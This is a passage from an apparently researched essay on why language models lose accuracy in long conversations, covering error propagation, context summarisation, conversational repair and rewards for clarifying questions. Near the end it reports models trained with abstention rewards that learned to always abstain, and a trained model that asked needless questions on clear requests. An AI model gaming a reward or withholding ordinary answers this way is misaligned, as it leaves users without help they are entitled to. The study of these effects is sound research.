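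In the main comparison, the earlier replies came from whichever model the user had originally talked to. When the researchers repeated the test with each model reading its own earlier replies, two of the open models, GPT-OSS 20B and an 8B version of DeepSeek R1, did better with the user's messages alone. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 4B still did better with the full history. So even if GPT-5.2 carries a fault forward in one reply out of seven, its earlier replies seem to help more than they hurt.

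### Errors that lead to new errors

An error can do harm even when the model doesn't repeat it. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task so simple that the models hardly ever failed its first step. The prompt contains a dictionary of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user sends one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

The researchers counted a reply as right if it added the correct amount to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A model that made one mistake and then added correctly would therefore lose only one point. But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Qwen3 32B, the best of the small and medium-sized models, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

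Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of errors from the effect of length by writing the model's earlier answers themselves and varying how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more wrong answers. This is a fairer comparison than adding filler text, because only the correctness of the earlier answers changes, while their format and length stay the same.

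Larger models lost less accuracy as conversations grew longer, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but their accuracy still dropped as the share of wrong earlier answers rose.

The researchers suggest that this comes from the way models learn to predict text. In a transcript full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests a similar conflict by giving the model an instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, and then a series of ready-made replies that follow a different pattern.

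Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors in the running-total task. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Models without reasoning training still showed the effect when prompted to think step by step.

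That result may not transfer to ordinary chats. In the running-total task, a model can safely ignore its old answers because the user's messages and the dictionary contain everything it needs to work out the total again. But when a user asks for a change to the third paragraph of an essay, the model has to look back at the essay. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 was using reasoning, and Haiku still flagged one in seven of its replies.

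Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total before adding the next number. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks were so long that the models ran out of room and accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly benefited, and sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better, because a short history contains fewer old errors. This suits a running total, because the latest figure includes all the earlier numbers, but a travel plan may depend on something the user mentioned ten turns ago.

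The researchers then read records of failed attempts by AI agents at more realistic tasks and looked for cases where earlier mistakes seemed to have led to later ones. They found this pattern in roughly 20 per cent of failures in GAIA, a set of research questions, 33 per cent in a simulated online shop and 48 per cent in a simulated household. Because they read the records without intervening in the attempts, these figures measure only how often the pattern appears.

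### Inside the network

A model uses earlier text through *attention*, an operation that draws on previous tokens while processing the current one. Two accounts of how attention works suggest why an old reply can have so much influence.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model keeps recomputing its goal from the request in the prompt, rather than storing it, and chooses each next step by comparing that goal with its progress in the text so far. Information can pass from one token to a later one only through attention, and each such step uses up one of the network's layers, so whatever the model computes in its upper layers has few layers left in which to affect later text. As evidence, the paper reports that changing what some parts of the network read from the request could make a model switch to a different part of the task halfway through.

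If chats work the same way, a wrong guess in an old reply, such as the one about the Lisbon budget, is part of the "progress so far" every time the model reads the transcript.

The other account is that the user's original instructions may lose influence as the conversation grows. Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Closes*, measured the attention from newly generated tokens to the tokens that define the task. When they blocked that attention in Mistral, an open model, its recall of 20 facts fell from nearly perfect to 11 per cent. Without any pressure from a user, Mistral also broke the rules of its assigned persona more often than it did when a user was pushing it to break them.

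Some other models kept following their instructions with almost no attention to them, evidently because the information survived elsewhere in the network. Others failed even though simple classifiers could still detect the information in their activations, so a model can retain some trace of what the user asked for and still not act on it.

The researchers blocked attention on purpose, so the Mistral result shows what happens when a model can no longer read its instructions, not how often this happens in normal use. It also concerns forgotten instructions more than remembered errors. But the two problems may reinforce each other. By turn 6 of the Lisbon conversation, the user's one mention of 600 euros has been followed by five long replies that all interpret it the same way. Deleting those replies would remove the misreading and also make the user's own words a much larger share of the text.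 The replay experiment doesn't show which of these changes helped. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies the more general problem of how text in a prompt distracts a model.

### Cleaning the record

If old replies mislead a model, software can shorten or remove them before the model reads the transcript again. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary was among the best options in Huang and colleagues' tests, and it made the median new reply about 25 per cent shorter. In one conversation, a user asked for a function that divides the texts in a table into segments, and later for a different function that works on a single text. Given the full history, the model reused most of its old code and never wrote the second function. It wrote the right function when it had only summaries of its replies and so no old code to copy. Singh, Tu and colleagues propose software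 in *MT-OSC* that condenses the chat history automatically in the background. However, a summary, like a saved note, can preserve a wrong guess such as the one about the Lisbon budget.

Another option is to decide message by message whether the model should see its old replies. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability $\hat{p}$ that GPT-5 would prefer an answer based on the full history. Their filter keeps the replies if

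$$\hat{p} - \lambda\,\frac{l}{\bar{l}} \geq \tau,$$

where $l$ is the length of the model's earlier replies, $\bar{l}$ is the average length, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are settings that determine how much the filter favours shorter histories. At one setting, it kept more than 99 per cent of the performance of the full history while using 87 per cent of the text.

The saving is modest, and the classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 score of 0.61. It also predicts which answer a judge will prefer, not whether an answer contains an error. Language models have trouble choosing the relevant history too. *Beyond Continuity* describes models that miss a change of topic and carry over context that no longer applies.

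ERGO, a method that Khalid and colleagues proposed in 2025, rewrites all the user's messages as a single prompt and leaves out the model's replies when it detects that the conversation is deteriorating. The name stands for "entropy-guided resetting for generation optimization". Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means that the model is unsure how to continue. According to Huang and colleagues, ERGO can work better than keeping the full history on maths and coding tasks spread over several turns, but Khalid and colleagues tested it only on artificial conversations. A reset based on uncertainty could also miss a confident mistake, and nothing in the Lisbon dialogue suggests that the model was unsure about the budget.

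Users can clear earlier errors from the context by starting a new chat. Huang and colleagues describe a WildChat user who was working with GPT-4 on a genetic algorithm, a program that improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. The population was supposed to stay at 10, but the user saw it vary between 5 and 7. The model's first fix reduced it to 2, the second produced 8, and the third brought it back to 2. Each time, the model adjusted the same few lines without checking the function that created new candidates. The user then asked for a summary of the conversation, including the code, to paste into a new chat.

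A new chat would remove the failed explanations, but this summary would bring the faulty code along. It is safer to copy over only the user's request and the parts of the work the user has checked. Leaving out everything can also hurt performance, as it did for the web agents in *DynaRev*, which did worse after a complete reset because they had to repeat useful work.

### Replies that only the user can see

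When software hides an old reply from the model, the reply usually stays on the user's screen, so the user will naturally assume that the model can still read it. In Lewis's account of common ground, a conversation can be the basis for a shared belief only if everyone has information about it. Here the model has only part of the conversation. The user may not know this, and the model's input may not show that anything is missing.

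Leaving a model's earlier replies out of its context causes a problem when the user refers back to one. In Huang and colleagues' data, 33.1 per cent of later messages referred to an earlier turn without giving concrete feedback. After asking for references, one user wrote "The second one is not working." A model given only the user's messages could not identify the second one. The researchers suggest keeping a short summary of each reply and loading the full text when a message refers to it, which would solve this case if the software detected the reference.

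Repair is especially prone to failure because it depends on identifying the trouble source. If the user asks "Are you sure?", the model has no specific answer to check. If the user says "No, 600 each", that gives the model the right budget, but the model can't identify which of its earlier suggestions were based on the wrong one.

Hiding the replies would not have settled the Lisbon misunderstanding either, because the model would still have to guess what the user meant by "600 euros". If it now guessed 600 each, its advice would contradict the table on the user's screen, and it couldn't explain why without a record of that table.

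The alternative is to keep the old replies and add a visible correction, such as "The budget is 600 euros each, so the table above is out of date." The user and the model then have the same record, including the mistake. But the old figure stays in the transcript, and the model may still use it, just as GPT-5.2 wrote "You're right" but kept the imports it had made up.

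## Does missing repair explain the decline?

An unrepaired error can mislead a model for the rest of a conversation, so missing repair is an obvious suspect for the decline over many turns. The argument goes like this:

1. Users' requests often leave room for misunderstanding.
2. Models seldom start repair.
3. Unrepaired errors shape later replies.
4. Users' corrections remove these errors only sometimes.
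5. So missing repair causes much of the decline.

The premises alone don't establish that missing repair explains the decline, because they don't show how much of the decline comes from misunderstandings rather than from hard tasks, long transcripts or arithmetic mistakes. Calling missing repair a cause means claiming that models would do much better if someone made the repairs. On present evidence, missing repair probably explains part of the decline, but nobody has measured how much.

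### How well the premises hold up

Sharded tests leave room for misunderstanding by design because the first message omits most of the task. Real requests are often more complete, and Huang and colleagues found that more than a third of later messages needed no conversation history. Failures can also have other causes. For *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), one researcher read 11 failed customer-service conversations in which a model had to fix simulated phone faults. Only one failure seemed to come from the model's own earlier replies. In four the model never tried the right fix, and in four it ran out of turns. This is weak evidence, but it shows why we can't assume that a failed conversation contained a misunderstanding.

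Models rarely asked clarifying questions, at least up to 2025. But the human assistants in Shaikh and colleagues' comparison asked them just as rarely, and their users had to correct or reword much less than the models' users did. The number of questions therefore can't fully explain the difference. Sharded tests can't show whether more questions would help, because the simulated user reveals about one detail per turn whether or not the model asks.

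The replay experiments showed that unrepaired errors affect later replies, but the average effect may be small. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" in 2,973 finished sharded conversations, then had the model write its last reply again. Scores rose by 2.7 points out of 100. Spreading the tasks over several turns had lowered the same five models' scores by between 14 and 22 points, so replacing the old replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

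That average combines large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. Scores rose by 22 points on calls to software tools but fell by 13 on Python code, perhaps because the model lost useful drafts along with its mistakes. Across the tasks graded right or wrong, blanking the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, though some of these results would probably have changed in any rerun.

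The harm also seems to come from a few passages. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested 111 passages from models' replies by regenerating the last turn with and without each one. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average, but 16 passages changed it by at least 25 points, when about nine would be expected to do so by chance. If a few passages cause most of the harm, repair has an advantage over wholesale deletion because it can correct the error and leave the rest alone.

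Users' corrections often fail. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, one model, when challenged, fixed at most 62.1 per cent of its wrong answers to solvable problems and about 20 to 30 per cent of its wrong answers to unsolvable ones. But failed corrections can't explain the drop in sharded tests, because the simulated user in those tests never corrects the model's assumptions.

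### A mismatch between user and model

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, and this missing correction is central to it. When a model makes a false assumption in a sharded test, the "lazy" simulated user supplies the next detail without objecting, and the model treats that as agreement. Liu and colleagues consider early guesses reasonable, since training rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones. They attribute the problem to a mismatch between how users speak and how models interpret them, since a brief follow-up can mean "go on" from one person and "that's not what I wanted" from another.

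They divide a model's performance into two parts. If $C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ a possible intention and $R$ the reply, then

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C).$$

The first factor, $P(R \mid I)$, describes how the model carries out a task once the intention is clear. The second, $P(I \mid C)$, describes how it infers the intention from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that spreading a task over turns damages only the inference. If the user has left out a necessary fact, several intentions fit the transcript equally well, and the model defaults to what an average user would mean. A larger model estimates the average user more accurately but still can't infer what this particular user wants. They conclude that neither scale nor better training alone can close the gap.

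This argument is right about the first turn of the Lisbon example, since no model, however large, can deduce "600 each" from "600 euros". But a model can be trained to ask for the missing fact. The argument also applies poorly to the end of a sharded conversation, when the user has provided every detail. Any remaining loss must come from how the model uses the transcript. Training can change that, and training on single-prompt answers recovers much of the loss.

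Liu and colleagues argue that scale doesn't help, because models of all sizes in the original study lost about 60 per cent of their performance. But that study, by Laban and colleagues, reported an average loss of 39 per cent, so 60 per cent seems to be the share that models kept. The loss was similar across those models, but that doesn't rule out a better-trained model avoiding it.

Their remedy is a *mediator*, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The assistant sees only this request. Another model compares failed conversations with successful single prompts, five for each kind of task, and turns the differences into rewriting rules for the mediator. The table gives average scores on code, database queries, tool calls and maths.

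| Model | Single prompt | Shards | Shards with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2's single-prompt average, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered about 60 per cent of the loss for each model. With GPT-4o mini, an ordinary summary of the conversation raised the score only to 54.7, and a memory system that stored facts about the user raised it to 56.5.

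The mediator had no facts about the task beyond those in the transcript, so its success is evidence against the claim that the necessary information was missing. It was instructed to use only details from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, so it removed old errors as well as clarifying the request. Liu and colleagues don't report a test in which the assistant saw the user's original messages without the old replies, which would have separated the two effects. They also didn't test whether the mediator adapts to individuals, since, as they acknowledge, the simulated users all behave similarly.

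This explanation overlaps with the missing-repair explanation, since a user who never says "No, 600 each" is also failing to make a repair. The two differ mostly in the remedy. Liu and colleagues favor better interpretation of the user's messages over more repair.

### Deleting a reply is not repair

When scores rise after software deletes the model's old replies, this shows that the replies did harm, but not that repair would have prevented it. Unlike repair, deletion doesn't let the user and the model know what has changed, so the model may make the same wrong guess again. A mediator can also improve the final answer without the user learning that the model had misunderstood.

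*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* comes closer to testing repair. Before the model replied, a separate "analyser" worked out the request from the user's messages alone and listed where the earlier replies did not match it. In one condition, the software added this analysis to the conversation and kept the old replies. In another, it discarded the old replies and built a new context from the request and any work the analyser had judged correct. The table gives average scores on sharded tasks that GPT-5.2 had often failed.

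| Model | Conversation unchanged | Replies deleted | Analysis added, replies kept | Context rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.3 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 74.3 |

Adding the analysis worked almost as well as rebuilding the context, so these models could often recover with their old errors still in the context. That is encouraging for repair, but the analysis also restated the whole request. In a smaller test with GPT-5 mini, the restatement alone scored 63 per cent on code and 40 per cent on database queries, compared with 53 and 32 per cent when the list of errors was included. These are single runs on 19 and 25 tasks, but they suggest that most of the improvement came from the restatement.

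The same experiments suggest why models are bad at starting repair. When the analyser could see the old replies while working out the request, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 80 to 40 per cent on maths and from 53 to 11 per cent on code, worse than with no analysis. A model that rereads its own conversation may misread the request again. Faithful summaries had a similar weakness. A model told to condense the conversation, but not to look for errors, flagged none in 340 summaries. Morosini and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was poor at locating its own misreadings, and that conversations recovered in 41 per cent fewer steps when Loci chose which ones to check.

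### Long transcripts, artificial tasks and hard questions

Transcript length probably contributes to the decline in very long conversations, but it explains much less in sharded tests, which usually last only a few turns. Sinha and colleagues found that models had gotten worse by turn 100 even when every earlier answer was correct. In a test on 264 sharded conversations, Li and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", repeated to keep each reply the same length as the original. Scores rose by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 when the replacements were short.

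The complaint that researchers split the tasks artificially is harder to dismiss. Huang and colleagues call the sharded set-up narrow because real users change the subject and ask self-contained questions. The simulated user can also distort the task when it rewords a shard. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* excluded 9 of 73 difficult tasks because the user's messages had lost or changed a detail needed for the answer.

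Their results for GPT-5.4 mini on 107 database tasks also support this complaint. The model scored 94.4 per cent with a single prompt, 56.1 per cent with shards sent over several turns, and 63.6 per cent with the shards joined into one message. About four fifths of the loss therefore remained when there were no earlier replies to carry an error forward. These results cover one model on one kind of task, and in the original study models lost only about 5 per cent of their scores when they received the shards as a list.

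But Liu and colleagues still found a large drop when they put the shards in a logical order, so that no detail arrived before the one it depended on. Laban and colleagues think their tests probably underestimate the problem, because real conversations are less orderly than simulated ones. Both sides could be right, since the shards may exaggerate one cause of decline while the simple simulated user leaves out others, such as changes of mind.

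Hard tasks can also produce several errors that look as if one caused the next, which may explain the clusters of corrections in WildChat. Experiments can easily be misread in the same way. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 answers containing a false fact followed by further claims, replaced the first false fact with the true one, and had the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent. Substituting a *different* false fact worked about as well, so the drop doesn't show that the first error caused the later ones. When asked separately, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases, so many of the later errors may have come from gaps in their knowledge. The study covers errors within one answer, but a test across turns also needs a control that substitutes a different false fact.

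### Does repair need understanding?

Pütz and Esposito argue that chatbots handle trouble in conversation by using people's feedback without understanding it. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people can communicate without sharing thoughts if each can make something of what the other says. On this view, a chatbot can take part in a conversation as long as the human understands what is said, even if the chatbot doesn't.

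Pütz and Esposito's examples come from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. They told it, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke", and it sympathised about the violin. When they replied that they hadn't meant the violin and that the bottle broke, it described the accident correctly. When they wrote instead that "the other thing" broke and left pieces of glass, it apologised and wrongly said that a bottle had been dropped. When they mentioned the glass without objecting, it switched to the bottle without acknowledging its mistake. Pütz and Esposito conclude that the successful repair was accidental and depended on the wording.

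In another example, they asked ChatGPT whether 9791 is prime. It wrongly said no, switched to yes after "Are you sure?", and went back to no when they asked again. They mention in a note that it later returned to the right answer and kept to it. They advise teaching users how to communicate with such systems rather than trying to make the systems understand.

One can reply that behaving correctly is enough. Clark and Schaefer's criterion requires understanding sufficient for current purposes, and people judge whether someone has met it by what that person says and does next. If the model planning the Lisbon trip accepts the correction "No, 600 each", changes the hotels and meals that depended on the old figure, and keeps using the new one, the friends get the plan they need, whether or not the model understands in some deeper sense.

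Pütz and Esposito could answer that behaviour without understanding fails when the wording changes. To interpret "the other thing", ChatGPT had to go back to the original sentence and read it differently. Someone who can do this only when the correction names the bottle hasn't understood what went wrong.

But this is also a difference in behaviour, so we can test for it by making the same correction in many different ways. A few failures by GPT-3.5 don't show that every language model must fail. Pütz and Esposito also point out, correctly, that the model processes the whole transcript afresh at each turn, but this doesn't determine what the model can work out from the transcript. Understanding may also not be enough for repair. Tsui found that models corrected errors in a user's message but left the same errors in their own text, so they had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it. To explain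 the decline, we need to know how reliably models repair misunderstandings, but we don't need to decide whether they understand them.

### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could test the argument by planting one error at a known turn. They would need conversations with a checkable result, such as a travel plan that has to fit a budget. At turn 2, they would insert a misreading into the model's reply, such as "600 euros for the three of you". They would then vary three things separately:

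- **Flagging.** The model's next reply either mentions the assumption or doesn't.
- **Correction.** The user either writes "No, 600 each" or carries on.
- **Cleaning.** The software either removes the faulty passage from the transcript or leaves it there.

This gives eight combinations. The researchers would also need the same conversation without the planted error, and the whole task in a single prompt. The most informative comparisons would be these:

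| Comparison | What a large difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Planted error or none, with no repair | The error carries over |
| Correction or none, with the faulty passage kept | Repair works even though the error stays in the transcript |
| Correction with or without cleaning | The old text does harm that repair can't undo |
| No planted error over several turns, or a single prompt | Something other than the planted error lowers scores |

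A flag alone can't tell the model what the user meant, so its main benefit would be to prompt the user to correct the error. A second version of the experiment should therefore let real people respond freely to the flag. Replays such as those by Li and colleagues can't show whether users would correct the error, because they keep the user's messages fixed. Researchers should also plant false facts, which a model might correct without help, and include conversations in which the model flags an assumption that was right. One control should replace the planted error with a different error, as Sadi and colleagues did.

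*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in models' written reasoning and separates three outcomes: the model corrects the error, silently bypasses it, or carries it through to a wrong answer. The final score alone would not distinguish the first two. The difference matters in a conversation because a silent bypass may give the user the right plan but leave them with a table that contradicts it.

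Morosini and colleagues have already run part of this experiment in a guessing game with planted misreadings. After a failure, it took 12 extra steps on average to reach the right answer when the system checked its suspected misreadings with the user, 30 when it deleted them without asking, and 64 when it started over. But repair began only after the failure was obvious, so the game doesn't show what would happen in a conversation like the one about Lisbon, where nobody noticed the error.

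The results could also be used to estimate how much of the decline missing repair explains. Let $q$ be the share of ordinary conversations that contain an unrepaired error of this kind, $h$ the number of points by which the error lowers a conversation's score, and $g$ the share of those points that timely repair restores. Repair would then raise the average score by about $q \times h \times g$. If, for illustration, 40 per cent of conversations contain such an error, the error lowers the score by 30 points, and repair restores 80 per cent of those points, the average score would rise by 9.6 points. If spreading a task over turns lowers the average score by 30 points in total, missing repair would explain about a third of the decline.

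## When to interrupt, and rewards that teach it

A question always costs the user some time, while a guess costs nothing if it is right. Timely repair is therefore a trade-off. A model should ask when the chance that it has misread the request, multiplied by the extra cost of finding out later, exceeds the cost of the question:

$$p \times L > c.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a misreading, $L$ is the extra cost of discovering it later, and $c$ is the cost of asking.

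A wrong guess wastes more time when more later turns depend on it. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, a question takes the user one minute, and each dependent turn wastes three minutes if the guess was wrong. With one dependent turn, the expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes, so the model should guess. With four, it is 2.4 minutes, so the model should ask, and asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a misreading is above about 8 per cent.

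Stating the guess can take less time than asking. If the model in the Lisbon example begins its plan with "That's 200 euros for each of you", the user needs perhaps five seconds to read it. Even if users notice a wrong guess only half the time, stating it saves 18 seconds on average when just one turn depends on the guess.

The model can apply the rule again at every turn. A question can't recover time already wasted, so it usually saves the most time before the first turn that depends on the answer. But new evidence can make a later question worthwhile. If the Lisbon user writes "These places look a bit grim", the chance of a misreading might rise from 20 to 50 per cent, and the question would then be worth asking even with one turn left.

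Both sides of the rule are hard to estimate. Su and Cardie found that most models label many clear questions as ambiguous, which suggests that the models estimate $p$ poorly. The burden of a question is more than the minute it takes, because answering one can make users less careful. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered clarifying questions also wrote fewer follow-up requests.

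### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Software designers faced this trade-off long before chat models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a program that examined emails as people opened them in Microsoft Outlook. It estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on $p$, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

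Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if not. The expected value of acting, for example, is

$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted}).$$

The program picks the option with the highest expected value. Suppose the right choice between acting and doing nothing is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. If $p$ is the probability that acting is right, acting is worth $p$ and doing nothing is worth $1-p$. The program should do nothing when $p$ is below 20 per cent, act when it is above 80 per cent, and ask in between. If the user is busy and asking is worth only 0.6, the range for asking shrinks to between 40 and 60 per cent. Loci, the method that Morosini and colleagues use to find a misreading, also has two thresholds with questions in between.

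LookOut's fourth option was to do less. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. A travel assistant could similarly start with free sights, which suit either budget, and leave the hotels until the budget is clear.

A wrong guess by LookOut did little harm, because the user could close the window. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to language models and tasks with higher stakes. Their method weighs the expected benefit of a user's answer against the effort of giving it. Across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

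*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) introduces a similar method that achieved more with fewer questions than several alternatives, including a model fine-tuned to ask questions. The method scores a question by how much the answer would improve the result, rather than by how much uncertainty it would remove. For example, asking the Lisbon friends whether they prefer window seats would remove some uncertainty but wouldn't improve the result, because they have already bought their flights.

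How disruptive a question is also depends on what else the model can do while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that work on several tasks and share one human. An agent can work on another task until the answer comes, but each question takes up attention the human could give to something else.

### Why people let misunderstandings pass

People don't always repair a misunderstanding, even when they suspect one. *We're running out of fuel* explains this with three factors: whether people know about the misunderstanding, how much it harms them, and how much trouble it would be to repair.

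The title comes from Avianca Flight 52, which crashed near New York in 1990. The first officer told air traffic control, "We're running out of fuel", and the controller answered, "Okay". The crew had not used the standard words for an emergency, so the controller assumed the plane was not in immediate danger. The crew and the controller both had strong reason to repair the misunderstanding, but neither knew about it.

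Herbert Clark once ordered English breakfast tea in a café. When the server asked, "That was Earl Grey?", Clark said "Right," though he knew the server was mistaken. He later wrote that speakers may accept a misunderstanding because correcting it seems too trivial, disruptive or embarrassing.

These examples illustrate the three factors but don't show how much each one matters. They suggest that a model can't treat a user's silence as strong evidence of agreement. Like the first officer, the Lisbon user didn't know there had been a misunderstanding.

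### Why rating one reply at a time favours guesses

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest that models rarely ask clarifying questions because raters compare single replies without seeing what follows. On this account, a complete answer looks more useful than a question, even if the answer rests on a guess.

Suppose a model can either guess what the user meant or ask. Its guesses are right 80 per cent of the time, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. If the reward depends only on the first reply, guessing earns 0.8 on average and asking earns nothing. If the reward also counts what follows, the model can use the user's clarification to give the right answer every time. Asking then earns 1 minus a penalty for the interruption, while guessing still earns 0.8. Raters who don't know what the user meant may score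 a guess even higher, because a wrong plan for Lisbon can look as good as a right one.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The other asked about the user's preferences. The code scored higher for helpfulness. Both replies scored zero for correctness, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. But when the researchers simulated the next two or three turns and scored the result, the question scored clearly higher.

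### Judging a question by its outcome

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained models on short factual questions, many of which have several acceptable answers. For each question, they created one simulated user per answer. If the model asked for clarification, each simulated user replied according to its intended answer, and the model then gave its final answer. They scored both clarifying questions and direct answers by the share of simulated users who received their intended answer. Ties went to the direct answer so that the model would not learn to ask needlessly.

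The researchers turned these scores into preferences between replies and used those preferences for training. The F1 scores in the table measure how well the models' answers matched the answers users expected.

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuned on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
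| Always asks, then trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training on outcomes taught the models to ask better questions but was much less successful at teaching them when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so 56 per cent of the time and scored 24.3, while asking at random equally often scored 23.4.

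Part of the gain from asking may also come from hints given by the simulated users. Asking questions raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 even when the original request had only one meaning. During testing, GPT-4 played the user and knew the target answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. A real user who asks who played Annie doesn't know the actress's name, so they can't give such hints.

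CollabLLM, the method by Wu and colleagues, extends this idea to longer conversations. After each possible reply, GPT-4o mini plays a user with a particular goal and continues the conversation. The reward for reply $m_j$ is the average score of the conversations that could follow:

$$\text{Reward}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{conversation so far},\, m_j,\, \text{future turns})\right].$$

The score $R$ combines task success with an engagement rating and subtracts a length penalty. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on document editing, programming and maths, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Their main result is an 18.5 per cent improvement in task performance, but this is relative to low scores. The gains were 1.8 points out of 100 on documents, 2.0 on code and 4.0 on maths.

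The trained model also asked for clarification too often. On a separate test of questions about a text, it did so in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 per cent before training. But it answered only 72 per cent of clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent. If one request in five were ambiguous, about two thirds of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

### Rewards for holding back

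Other methods reward a model for recognising that it can't answer yet. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths and programming tasks split into shards. In most training dialogues, the model received every shard and earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In the rest, the researchers withheld some shards, and the model earned a reward of 1 for ending its last reply with "Abstain".

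The RLAAR method starts with complete problems and then moves to dialogues of two to five shards. It adds a shard only once the model's recent rewards reach 80 per cent of its early average on complete problems. Otherwise, long dialogues would produce too few successes to learn from.

Before training, Qwen3 8B's average score on sharded tasks was 62.6 per cent of its score when the same shards came in a single message. Training raised this to 75.1 per cent. The model also improved on database queries and software tool calls, although it had trained only on maths and code. It recognised 73.4 per cent of unsolvable dialogues, up from 33.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro left the sharded score almost unchanged.

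The balance between the two rewards mattered a great deal, as these results for the smaller Qwen3 1.7B show.

| Training dialogues that reward abstaining | Sharded score as a share of the single-message score | Unsolvable dialogues recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

At 50 per cent, a model that always abstains gets half the possible reward without solving anything. Li and colleagues found that models learn to always abstain much more easily than they learn to solve the problems.

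Abstaining is also different from asking for missing information. In these dialogues, the next shard arrives whatever the model writes, so "Abstain" works as well as a good question. But a real user who reads "I can't plan this yet" may not know what to add. The trained model often listed the missing facts before it abstained, but the reward didn't require this.

In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) use an even broader reward. Another model removes one or two conditions from a maths problem, then classifies the trained model's response. A clarifying question earns a reward of 1, but so does a discussion, a hedge or a refusal. On complete problems, only the right answer earns 1.

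| Accuracy on sharded maths | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.0% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |

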